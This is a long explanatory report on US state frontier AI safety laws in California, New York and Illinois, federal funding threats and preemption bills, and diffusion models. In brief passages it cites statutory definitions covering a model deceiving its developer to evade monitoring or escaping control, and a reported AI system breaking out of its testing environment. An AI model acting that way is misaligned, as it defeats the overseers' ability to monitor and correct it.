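# Which US states write AI safety rules when defying Washington is costly

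## Which states have AI safety laws and what the laws require

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on artificial intelligence (AI), so most of the country's binding AI rules come from state legislatures. States need no permission to write them, because they have always made their own laws on public safety, consumer protection, employment and insurance, and AI now affects all of these. Since 2025, however, the federal government has threatened to withhold money from states whose AI laws it dislikes, to sue them, and to override their laws with federal law (preemption). A state "opts out" when it passes or keeps its own AI rules and accepts the federal penalty for doing so, not when it declines to regulate.

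The governors who have gone furthest on AI safety say they would prefer federal legislation. Illinois governor JB Pritzker said in July 2026 that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation" (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). He blamed special interests that profit from the lack of rules. California governor Gavin Newsom's office repeated the call for national regulation in September, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). But Newsom had also described California's own law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Two states have since followed it closely.

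### Many narrow laws, three broad ones

Most state AI laws deal with one product or use and have little to do with large-scale disasters. Georgia, Iowa and Nebraska have passed chatbot laws, and Colorado's revised AI act covers only automated decision-making, as Sidley's *Trending Issues in State AI Regulation* notes. California, Utah and Washington require certain companies to embed hidden data in AI-generated images, audio or video so that people can trace its source. Other statutes cover deepfakes, election ads, hiring software or insurers.

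A frontier AI safety law places safety duties on the developers of the most powerful models and aims to prevent harm on the scale of mass casualties. Such laws are rare, and totals of "state AI laws" provide almost no information about them because each total depends on which bills are left out. For example, the tracker that LexBlog (2026) carries counts only bills that can affect private companies that build or use AI. It excludes bills on government use of AI, insurance, education, legal settings, deepfakes, sexual material and election interference, among other subjects. This produces a far smaller count than including every bill that mentions "artificial intelligence".

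Even with an agreed definition, the number of enactments is a poor measure of how much a state regulates AI. Connecticut passed a single 74-page act in 2026 that would probably have been six bills in most states, according to *Connecticut's AI legislation*, by the law firm Davis Polk. Colorado replaced its broad AI act with a much narrower one the same month. Each counts as one enactment, though Connecticut added a great deal of regulation and Colorado removed some.

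### The three statutes

Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on September 29, 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a frontier AI bill that December, and in March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced its text with the current version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, on July 6, 2026. The law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Trump administration strongly opposed such state laws.

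| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 training operations | Same | Same |
| "Large" developer | Over $500 million yearly revenue | Same | Same |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes, from January 1, 2028 |
| Incident report to the state | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
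| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly, from January 1, 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
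| Who sues | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Developers pay the running costs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Duties begin | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, except as above |

**Coverage.** All three statutes define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains one is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the heavy duties and the main fines apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer must still report safety incidents, but it faces none of the penalties in the table if it fails to do so.

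The computing test is easy to apply but crude, because the amount of computation that went into a model is only a proxy for how dangerous the model is. A developer who achieved the same abilities with less computation would escape the test. California's legislators evidently worried about this. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to reconsider the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and legislators acknowledged in the act's findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks. Newsom had vetoed a broader frontier bill in 2024, complaining that it set strict standards by model size and paid too little attention to whether anyone was using the system in a high-risk setting. SB 53 still sorts models by size, but it mostly requires the developers it covers to publish and report information.

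The laws share one definition of "catastrophic risk": a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that harms many teenagers in separate incidents does not meet this definition, because the harms are not counted together.

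A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety plan, called a "frontier AI framework," that covers ten topics. These include how the company decides that a model has become capable enough to be dangerous, what it does then, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages risks from using its own models internally. The company chooses the thresholds itself, and the state can fine it for breaking its own plan, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the plan vague. New York limits this a little by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California and Illinois require only a description of how the company "approaches" it.

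According to the findings in both the California and New York statutes, the major developers already voluntarily published the kind of safety frameworks the laws require, but not all of them gave consistent or sufficient information. Every frontier developer must also post a short transparency report when it releases a model. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. About every three months, they must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use of their models.

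**Incidents.** The reporting deadlines look like the sharpest difference between California and the other two states. California gives developers 15 days from when they discover an incident. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. That can be before they discover it, which widens the gap.

The definition of a "critical safety incident" probably matters more than the deadline, and it is nearly the same everywhere. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from an actual catastrophe also counts. The only incident that counts without any harm is a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, and then only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.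 A company that lost control of a model would therefore not have to report it to any state if nobody was hurt, losses were nowhere near a billion dollars, and there was no sign of deception.

The public sees little of the incident reports because all three states exempt them from their public-records laws. The states promise anonymized yearly summaries, beginning in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

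Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires large developers to hire an outside auditor. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit checks whether the developer published what the law requires and followed its own framework. The auditor does not have to assess whether the framework is good or the model is safe.

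Early drafts of New York's bill included audits and whistleblower protection, but the final act dropped both, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In California, Newsom signed two more bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, on September 9, 2026. According to Xinhua, SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organizations, while AB 1405 orders a state registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029 and bars unregistered people from carrying out covered audits after that. On that account, the bills regulate who may audit but don't require frontier developers to hire an auditor, although CBS News ran the headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

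California may soon go further by executive action. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported, after a run of alarming incidents with AI systems, that Newsom had ordered state agencies in September to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill vetoed in 2024. On November 18 the state released next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). SB 53 contains no such standards, so by the end of 2027 California may well require more of developers than the statute does.

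**Money and enforcement.** A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that can incur it. For the largest developers the fine is negligible, and the embarrassment of a lawsuit from a state attorney general is probably the stronger deterrent. New York and Illinois also charge developers proportional shares of the cost of regulating them. This lowers the cost to the state treasury, which matters for fiscal capacity, a state's ability to raise its own money both to run a regulator and to do without a federal grant.

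All three statutes also let companies comply with federal rules instead of state ones in some cases. California and New York allow their agencies to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict. Illinois allows this substitution for its whole act, but only if the federal standard requires audits comparable to its own. California's SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts it.

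### Is there a fourth?

Connecticut comes closest to joining California, New York and Illinois on this list. The act that Governor Ned Lamont signed on May 27, 2026 uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as those three states' laws, and its frontier section took effect on October 1. But that section only protects whistleblowers. Davis Polk notes that it imposes no public disclosure duties on developers, and the attorney general can seek no more than $1,000 per violation. Connecticut has no safety-plan or incident-reporting requirement for frontier developers, so it does not belong on the list. The American Enterprise Institute's survey *Regulating the Frontier* (October 22, 2026) names only the other three states, and few legislatures meet in the last weeks of the year, so the list has probably not changed since.

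The three laws share whole definitions nearly word for word, and New York reached its current wording by replacing its own earlier text. Political scientists use the term policy diffusion for cases where one government's policy choices affect those of others. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the shared template is already a national standard in practice, since developers will offer their models in these states along with everywhere else. That is plausible for the published documents, which anyone in any state can read. It is less obviously true of the confidential reports, which only the three state governments receive unless they choose to share them.

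California, New York and Illinois, the three states with frontier AI laws, are all large, rich and governed by Democrats. California has the biggest economy of any state, New York the third biggest and Illinois the fifth. Texas and Florida, which rank second and fourth, have Republican governors and no frontier law. Massachusetts, New Jersey and Washington are also wealthy and had Democratic governors throughout their 2026 sessions, but none of them has passed such a law. Connecticut is richer per person than Illinois but went no further than protecting whistleblowers. Three cases are too few to show whether size, wealth or party made the difference.

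## How Washington makes a state AI law costly

The federal government can threaten a state AI law in three ways. It can withhold grants, which costs the state money but leaves the law in force. It can sue, but a lawsuit ends the law only if a judge agrees. Congress can preempt the law, though it has so far rejected or ignored every broad preemption proposal. The administration has therefore relied mostly on threats to withhold money, which it can make without anyone else's consent.

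### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senate rules keep provisions with no real budget effect out of such bills, so Senate Republicans rewrote the ban as a condition on BEAD, the $42.45 billion federal program that pays for internet connections in places without good service. Their version would have added $500 million to the program and barred any state that accepted any of the new money from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems."

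Split among the states, the $500 million was not much to give up, but Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, noticed a second change, to BEAD's rules for taking money back. It would have let the Commerce Department withdraw any BEAD grant, old or new, from a state that broke the condition. A state that took a little of the new money and later violated the moratorium by accident could have lost its whole share of the original $42.45 billion. States that took none of the new money also faced some risk, because if Commerce withdrew their existing grants for another reason, such as poor performance, it could award that money again only to states that complied with the moratorium. Bullock and Arnold also thought private companies could probably sue to stop a participating state from enforcing its AI laws.

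On July 1, 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from the bill. A late rewrite with an exemption for child online safety had failed to save it.

### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump signed the executive order "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence" on December 11, 2025. The order cannot override a state law, because an executive order only instructs federal agencies (Bullock 2025, *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*). But it could revive a proposal the Senate had just rejected, under which states would give up AI laws in exchange for broadband money.

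Section 4 of the plan gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish an evaluation of state AI laws that identified the "onerous" ones. Section 5(a) then required the department to issue a notice making states with onerous laws ineligible for non-deployment funds, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law." Non-deployment funds are what remains of a state's BEAD allocation after it pays to build its network. States had planned to spend this money on things like digital literacy classes and devices for people who lack them.

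The moratorium would have put BEAD money at risk mainly in states that chose to take a share of the new $500 million, while the order threatened money Congress had already allocated, in any state with a law the department disliked.

Section 5(b) reaches much further. It told every federal agency to identify which of its discretionary grants, those where it has some choice about who gets the money, it could withhold from states with disfavored AI laws. Bullock notes that Washington gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, more than a quarter of it discretionary. Each year's discretionary share is over ten times the non-deployment pool. Bullock expects most of these grants to be safe, because Congress never imagined agencies withholding them over AI. But some statutes give an agency so much freedom that it might be able to refuse a grant for almost any reason. Section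 5(b) also has no deadline, so a state cannot tell when the review is over.

The order does not make clear whether frontier AI safety laws count as onerous. A leaked draft from November 2025 attacked California's SB 53 by name and mocked the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risks. The final order criticized only Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Bullock thought this slightly improved SB 53's chances, making it a "merely probable" target rather than a "virtually certain" one.

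### What has happened to the money

The pool of money at stake is large because of an earlier decision by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which runs BEAD. In June 2025 NTIA voided the final plans it had approved, made states run new competitions open to cheaper technologies, and withdrew its approval for non-deployment spending. Those changes left more than $21 billion unclaimed, according to McGrail (2026) in *The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*. That is about half of the program's funding.

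The Commerce list was due in March 2026, and it is unclear whether the department published it. NTIA held listening sessions in the spring about how states might use the leftover money. On June 30, NTIA head Arielle Roth told a House subcommittee that guidance on about $20 billion would come "this summer," according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

On September 3, NTIA invited states to propose new network building for "newly identified unserved locations," such as homes that federal maps had missed or where another subsidized provider had defaulted. Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) reported that the agency did not say how much of the $21 billion it would spend this way and left other uses to "subsequent guidance." The article describes no condition about AI laws. The next day, NTIA said that more guidance on non-deployment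 money was not coming right away (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). States were still waiting on September 30, when senators pressed the agency again (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

Some of the pressure comes from the president's own party. In March, Republican senators Deb Fischer of Nebraska, Jerry Moran of Kansas and Susan Collins of Maine asked for another round of network building. After the September notice, Fischer said she would keep working to free the rest of the money for purposes such as precision agriculture. A long fight over AI conditions is awkward for the administration because Republican senators from rural states want this money spent.

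Three questions were apparently still open in early December 2026: how much money the new building round would use, what states could do with the remainder, and whether an AI law would disqualify a state from getting any of it.

A state can accept federal money and still dispute the terms attached to it. In November California accepted $1.4 billion in BEAD deployment money, which section 5(a) does not cover. Consumer advocates had urged Newsom to turn it down because they feared the conditions would effectively nullify the state's net neutrality law, which limits how internet providers can treat different kinds of traffic. California said it still wanted to enforce its rules, according to Neenan (2026), in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*. A state could try the same with an AI condition, but it would risk having to repay money it had already spent.

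### Why an unexecuted threat can still deter

No state seems to have lost non-deployment money over an AI law, because NTIA had not made that money available to any state. The threat of losing it can still change what legislatures do.

Legislators have to vote on a bill long before they learn whether the federal government will punish their state for it. Bullock points out that even if they expect to win in court, the prospect of waiting years for federal money may deter some of them. A broadband office that has lined up training programs and contractors cannot easily keep them on hold during an appeal.

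The threat also reaches more states because there is no published list of targets. A list would reassure the states left off it, but without one, any legislature considering an AI bill has to guess whether Commerce would object. Not naming states helps the administration in court, too, because judges generally want a concrete decision to review, and a state that has not been denied anything has little to complain about. The White House can also pressure legislators directly, as it did over a Utah bill in 2026.

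But the delay also hurts the administration, because while every state is waiting for its non-deployment money, a state with a strict AI law is no worse off than a state with none. Each missed date probably also makes the threat less believable. Connecticut and Illinois both passed AI laws in 2026 despite the order. It is much harder to count the bills that legislators dropped or never introduced because of the threat, so the laws that passed are poor evidence of how well it works.

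The threat does not affect every state equally. During the 2025 moratorium fight, Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, whom Bullock quotes, argued that small conservative states with large rural populations need BEAD money, while California and New York can afford to do without it. If they are right, the condition mostly deters states that were already less likely to write frontier laws.

### Is the condition on broadband money legal?

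No court has ruled on the condition, because NTIA has not yet imposed it. The answer depends mainly on the text of the BEAD statute.

Congress fixed each state's allocation by formula, based on its share of the country's unserved locations. Before approving a state's spending plan, NTIA must find that the proposed use of the funds is "in the public interest" and serves the statute's purposes. The uses the statute allows include network construction, mapping, wiring for apartment buildings, devices for residents, and any other use that NTIA decides is necessary for the program's goals. If a state fails to use its allocation, NTIA must redistribute the money by the same formula.

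Trump's order cites the approval and spending provisions as the source of Commerce's power. The administration's case is that AI applications increase demand for fast connections, so state laws that hold back AI make federally funded networks less valuable. On this reasoning, NTIA could consider a state's AI laws when deciding whether its plan is in the "public interest," and the administration can say that Congress chose that broad phrase on purpose. The catch-all at the end of the spending list gives the agency some further discretion.

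McGrail, who works for the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, replies that NTIA has to judge how a state proposes to use the money, not the state's other laws. A plan to teach retirees to use email is no worse because the state also regulates chatbots. McGrail argues that if NTIA could refuse a state its allocation on such grounds, the formula and the redistribution rule would mean very little. McGrail also objects that the administration's theory has no limit. Cryptocurrency applications need fast networks too, so NTIA could also punish states for strict cryptocurrency rules.

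Even if a judge found the BEAD statute ambiguous, several rules of interpretation would favor the states. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to take on matters of vast economic and political significance. Congress must also state grant conditions unambiguously and make any intent to displace traditional state powers unmistakably clear. The statute never mentions AI. Congress also considered and refused a very similar bargain in 2025, which cannot help the administration, although judges usually give little weight to failed bills.

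The constitutional arguments are weaker. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let the federal government withhold some highway money from states with a drinking age under 21, but it set limits on such conditions. A condition must serve the general welfare, give states clear notice, relate to the program's purpose, and not require anything unconstitutional. It also must not be so coercive that "pressure turns into compulsion."

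The Court has found a funding condition too coercive only once in modern times, in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). Under the Affordable Care Act, states that refused to expand Medicaid stood to lose all their Medicaid money, over 10 percent of a typical state's budget. By McGrail's estimate, the most exposed states now risk a one-time loss of non-deployment money worth about 2 to 3 percent of one year's spending. Bullock thinks the condition is arguably coercive anyway, but McGrail's estimate makes that hard to believe for the BEAD money alone. The argument would be stronger if agencies used section 5(b) to withhold many grants from the same state at once.

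Whether the condition relates to the program's purpose is a closer question, but McGrail argues that the answer will follow from how the judge reads the statute. A judge who accepts that AI laws affect the value of broadband networks will probably find the condition related to broadband, while one who rejects that will rule for the states on the statute without reaching the constitutional question.

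States have a recent precedent in their favor. In 2025 the Department of Transportation tried to require all its grant recipients to help enforce federal immigration law. That November, a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the requirement exceeded the department's authority, was arbitrary, and violated the Constitution's Spending Clause.

BEAD decisions are harder to challenge in court than transport grant decisions, and this is the administration's best protection. Congress exempted NTIA's BEAD decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law states usually use to challenge arbitrary agency actions. It also sent challenges to a single court in Washington, D.C., which must uphold NTIA's decisions unless they involved corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. States could argue that these limits do not apply to decisions outside NTIA's authority, because such decisions are not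 made "under" the BEAD statute. But the Supreme Court recently described that route as narrow in *NRC v. Texas*. Courts are more reluctant to bar constitutional claims, so the weaker constitutional arguments may still matter.

The states probably have the better reading of the statute, but their chance of winning depends more on whether a judge will let them argue it.

### Lawsuits against state laws

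Section 3 of the order required the Attorney General to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Justice Department set it up in January 2026.

One argument against state AI laws is that they burden interstate commerce too heavily. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states, and courts have long inferred a limit on how much states may interfere with it, even when Congress has done nothing. This limit is called the dormant commerce clause. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in 2025 that laws like New York's RAISE Act fail the test in *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which bars state laws whose burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with their local benefits.

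Bullock finds this argument unpersuasive. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state law is generally valid unless it deliberately favors the state's own businesses, and the frontier laws apply equally to developers everywhere. To accept the argument, a judge would also have to decide that a safety law will not make anyone safer, a policy judgment that courts normally leave to legislatures. A law that burdened only out-of-state developers would be at serious legal risk, but none of the three frontier statutes does that.

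The other argument is that existing federal regulations already preempt the state laws, but there are hardly any federal AI regulations. A company facing serious costs from a preempted state law could also sue without the government's help.

Companies have since begun to sue, and the Justice Department has joined in. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of real people, in federal court. In August 2026 the department filed a statement of interest supporting xAI, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Such a filing lets the federal government argue a point in a case between other parties, and it is cheaper than bringing a suit and carries less risk of an embarrassing loss. Colorado's original AI act also drew a lawsuit.

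Minnesota has no frontier AI law, so this case will reveal little about how the three frontier statutes would fare. But it suggests that the administration will challenge laws that have a lot of public sympathy. The order's exemption for child safety covers only the proposal to Congress in section 8 and does not limit the task force.

Under section 5(b), agencies can consider withholding discretionary grants from a state whose law the task force has challenged. The state could therefore lose grant money while the case is pending, even if it eventually wins.

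In November the department announced a separate task force to police misuse of AI. It will coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and act as the main link to the White House's "Super Intelligence Force" (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

### Preemption without Congress

The order also asked two independent agencies to look for ways to override state laws. Section 6 told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Such a standard could directly affect the frontier laws, which consist mostly of reporting duties. But an agency needs authority from Congress to preempt state law, and Congress gave the FCC power over telecommunications services, which do not include AI models. Even Lawrence Spiwak, who supports preemption, called the idea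 "a Quixotic exercise in futility."

Section 7 told the Federal Trade Commission to argue that some state laws force AI models to deceive consumers. The argument targets bans on algorithmic discrimination, which the administration says push models toward false answers. Colorado's act prohibited only differences in treatment that were already unlawful, Bullock notes, and nothing in it required a false output. The administration's July 2026 proposal against state AI laws nevertheless specifically mentioned the Colorado act, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026), although the state had already repealed it.

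### Preemption by Congress

Congress can override state AI laws if its members agree on how. The White House published its own framework in March 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the framework would bar states from regulating AI development, on the ground that it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. States would keep their general laws against fraud and those protecting consumers and children, and would still decide how their own agencies use AI.

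The first detailed bipartisan attempt to preempt state AI laws came in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have stopped states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, in the words of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but left them free to regulate how people use and deploy AI. The three-year limit would have forced Congress to revisit the subject.

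The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) said the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws by making their main requirements national, with state attorneys general able to help enforce them. It used the word "preempt" only for California's law on publishing summaries of training data and part of its law on labeling AI-generated media. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, warned that the language could preempt all three frontier laws. Either way, a state legislature could no longer strengthen its own rules.

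The draft drew objections from both sides. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. LawAI, the research institute that published Bullock's analysis, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

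The sponsors then moved in that direction. On July 23 Obernolte, Trahan and two more members from each party introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), numbered H.R. 9925. The two proposals treat state law differently:

| | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| State laws barred | Laws specifically regulating AI model development | New substantive duties on developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting |
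| Three state frontier laws | Replaced by federal versions | Sponsors aim to displace them |
| California's training-data law | Preempted | Probably survives |
| State laws on using AI | Preserved | Preserved if they put no substantive duties on developers over model development, training, evaluation or release |
| Expiry | Three years | None in the section on state laws |

Under Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act, its preemption clause, no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three areas in the table. Litigators could dispute the word "new". It could mean new compared with the federal rules, or new since the act passed, in which case the three existing statutes might survive. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at exactly those three statutes, but a court would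 start from the text and might give one member's summary little weight.

Section 9(c), the savings clause, would still let states enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors from AI-related harms, and set rules for their own agencies' use of AI.

Whistleblower protections fall outside the three barred areas, so Connecticut's section and the similar protections in California and Illinois would probably stand. A state rule that required a developer to add a safeguard before releasing a model would also fall outside them, because it would not be a disclosure, audit or incident-reporting rule. Section 9(b) does not obviously forbid such a rule, although a developer could still argue that it conflicts with the federal scheme. California's planned mandatory safety standards, which go beyond the statute, might therefore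 outlast it.

The bill is in several ways stricter than the state laws it would replace. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model would count as a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt, which would close the biggest gap in the state definitions. The announcement from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, cited an advanced AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside organizations to assess whether their safety measures are adequate, whereas Illinois auditors check only whether a company followed its own plan. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

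The federal duties start at the same computing threshold as the state ones, but section 9(b) protects every AI developer, including those below the threshold, from state rules in the three areas. If a smaller model turned out to be dangerous, no federal duty would apply to it and no state could require its developer to disclose the risks. The section-by-section summary describes a power for federal officials to raise the thresholds by regulation, but no power to lower them.

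The bill has little time left to pass. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action beyond the bill's referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins in early January 2027 has to start again.

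Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to persist but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. Trahan will be in the majority and can reintroduce the bill with Obernolte. The states with frontier laws are all Democratic strongholds, so their members of Congress will probably ask for more federal safety rules, or less preemption, in exchange for their votes. Trump can veto any bill that leaves too much to the states until January 2029.

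## How researchers explain the spread of laws between states

American states have always borrowed laws from one another, and political scientists have developed methods for studying this across hundreds of subjects, from highway departments to smoking bans. The same methods can help predict which states will write AI rules. However, most of the research on federal pressure covers cases where the federal government paid states to pass a law, whereas it now threatens to punish them for passing AI rules.

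### Fast states and S-shaped curves

Walker (1969), in *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States*, collected the dates on which states adopted 88 programs and scored each state on how quickly it adopted them. For each program, the first state to adopt got 0, while the last state to adopt and any state that never did got 1. A state that adopted ten years into a twenty-year spread got 0.5. Walker averaged each state's numbers and subtracted the result from 1, so a higher score meant faster adoption. New York came first with 0.656, followed by Massachusetts and California. Illinois was 13th of 48, and Mississippi came last with 0.298.

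The fast states tended to be large, rich, urban and industrial. The score correlated with population at 0.59 and with average income at 0.55. Walker argued that a state with spare money and skilled staff has the means to experiment and can survive a failure. The three frontier states fit this explanation well. But the score is an average, and even low-scoring Mississippi was the first state to adopt a general sales tax.

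Twenty states closely followed California's 1931 "fair trade" law, which let manufacturers set minimum retail prices, and ten of them even copied two serious typographical errors.

Gray (1973), in *Innovation in the States*, asked how the number of adopters grows over time. Gray's model assumes that officials from states with a law meet officials from states without it, and that some of these meetings lead to a new adoption:

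$$A_{t+1} - A_t = b\,A_t\,(L - A_t)$$

Here $A_t$ is the share of states that have the law in year $t$, $L$ is the largest share that will ever adopt it, and $b$ measures how often contact leads to adoption. Growth is slow at first because there are few adopters to learn from, and slow at the end because few states are left to persuade. It is fast in between, so a graph of total adoptions looks like a stretched S. The model includes the ceiling $L$ because some states may never adopt. For fair housing laws, Gray put $L$ at 39 percent of states.

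The curve fit all twelve education, welfare and civil rights laws Gray studied, but a simpler model without the contact term fit six of them about as well.

Gray also doubted that some states are innovative in general. States that were early to adopt one law were often late to adopt another. Of 66 pairs of laws, only 11 had a rank correlation of 0.5 or more, and 16 had a negative correlation. Civil rights laws were the exception, with an average correlation of 0.67. If AI safety becomes as politically divisive as civil rights was, a state's record on other AI bills will probably predict what it does next better than a general reputation for being progressive.

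### The event history model

Gray's curve predicts how many states will adopt a law but not which ones. Walker's score ranks the states, but it gives each a single number for decades in which its wealth and politics changed a great deal. In a 1990 study of state lotteries, Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry addressed both problems by putting a state's own features, its internal determinants, into the same model as the influence of neighbors that had already acted. Connor and Clauset (2018), in *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law*, credit them with introducing event history analysis to this field.

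The model estimates the probability that a state adopts a law in a given year if it has not yet done so:

$$h_{it} = P(\text{state } i \text{ adopts in year } t \mid \text{no adoption before } t)$$

$$\log\frac{h_{it}}{1-h_{it}} = \alpha_t + \beta X_{it} + \gamma N_{it}$$

The left side of the second equation is the logarithm of the odds of adoption. This lets the right side be a simple sum, because any total converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. The term $\alpha_t$ is the baseline for year $t$, which is the same for every state and captures the effect of national events, such as a scandal that makes every legislature more interested in the subject. $X_{it}$ contains the internal determinants, which for AI might be income, party control and industry presence, and $\beta$ contains their weights. $N_{it}$ measures what other states have already done, such as the share of neighbors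 with the law, and $\gamma$ is its weight. With a weight of 0.7, each one-unit increase in a variable roughly doubles the odds of adoption.

The model needs both kinds of term because neighboring states resemble each other. Two adjacent, wealthy, Democratic states might pass the same law in the same year without either influencing the other. If the model left out $X$, this would look like influence.

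The data have one row per state per year. The outcome is 0 until the state adopts the law and 1 in the year it does. The state then drops out of the data, since it can't adopt the law for the first time again. For frontier laws, California and New York would each have a 1 in 2025 and no row for 2026. Illinois would have a 0 in 2025 and a 1 in 2026. Texas would have a 0 every year, which also helps researchers estimate the model because it records years when a state could have adopted a law and didn't.

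The most important term to add to the model for opting out is $\delta F_{it}$, where $F_{it}$ is the federal money that state $i$ would lose by adopting in year $t$. If the threat of losing that money deters states, $\delta$ is negative. Three adoptions are too few to estimate $\delta$ reliably.

### Four reasons to copy a neighbor

A positive $\gamma$ shows that states follow one another, but not why. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) distinguished four possible reasons and tested them on antismoking laws in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000.

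The first is learning, where a government adopts a policy because it seems to have worked elsewhere. A legislature might wait to see whether California's incident reports turn up anything useful before requiring its own. New York and Illinois can't have done this, because California's first public summary is not due until 2027. They could mostly learn political lessons from California, such as whether a frontier AI bill could get past the industry's lobbyists and a wary governor. In Shipan and Volden's smoking data, when the share of a state's population living under local restrictions rose by ten percentage points, the odds that another city would adopt one rose by 49 percent. This measures the opportunity to learn, though, since they couldn't observe what city officials had learned.

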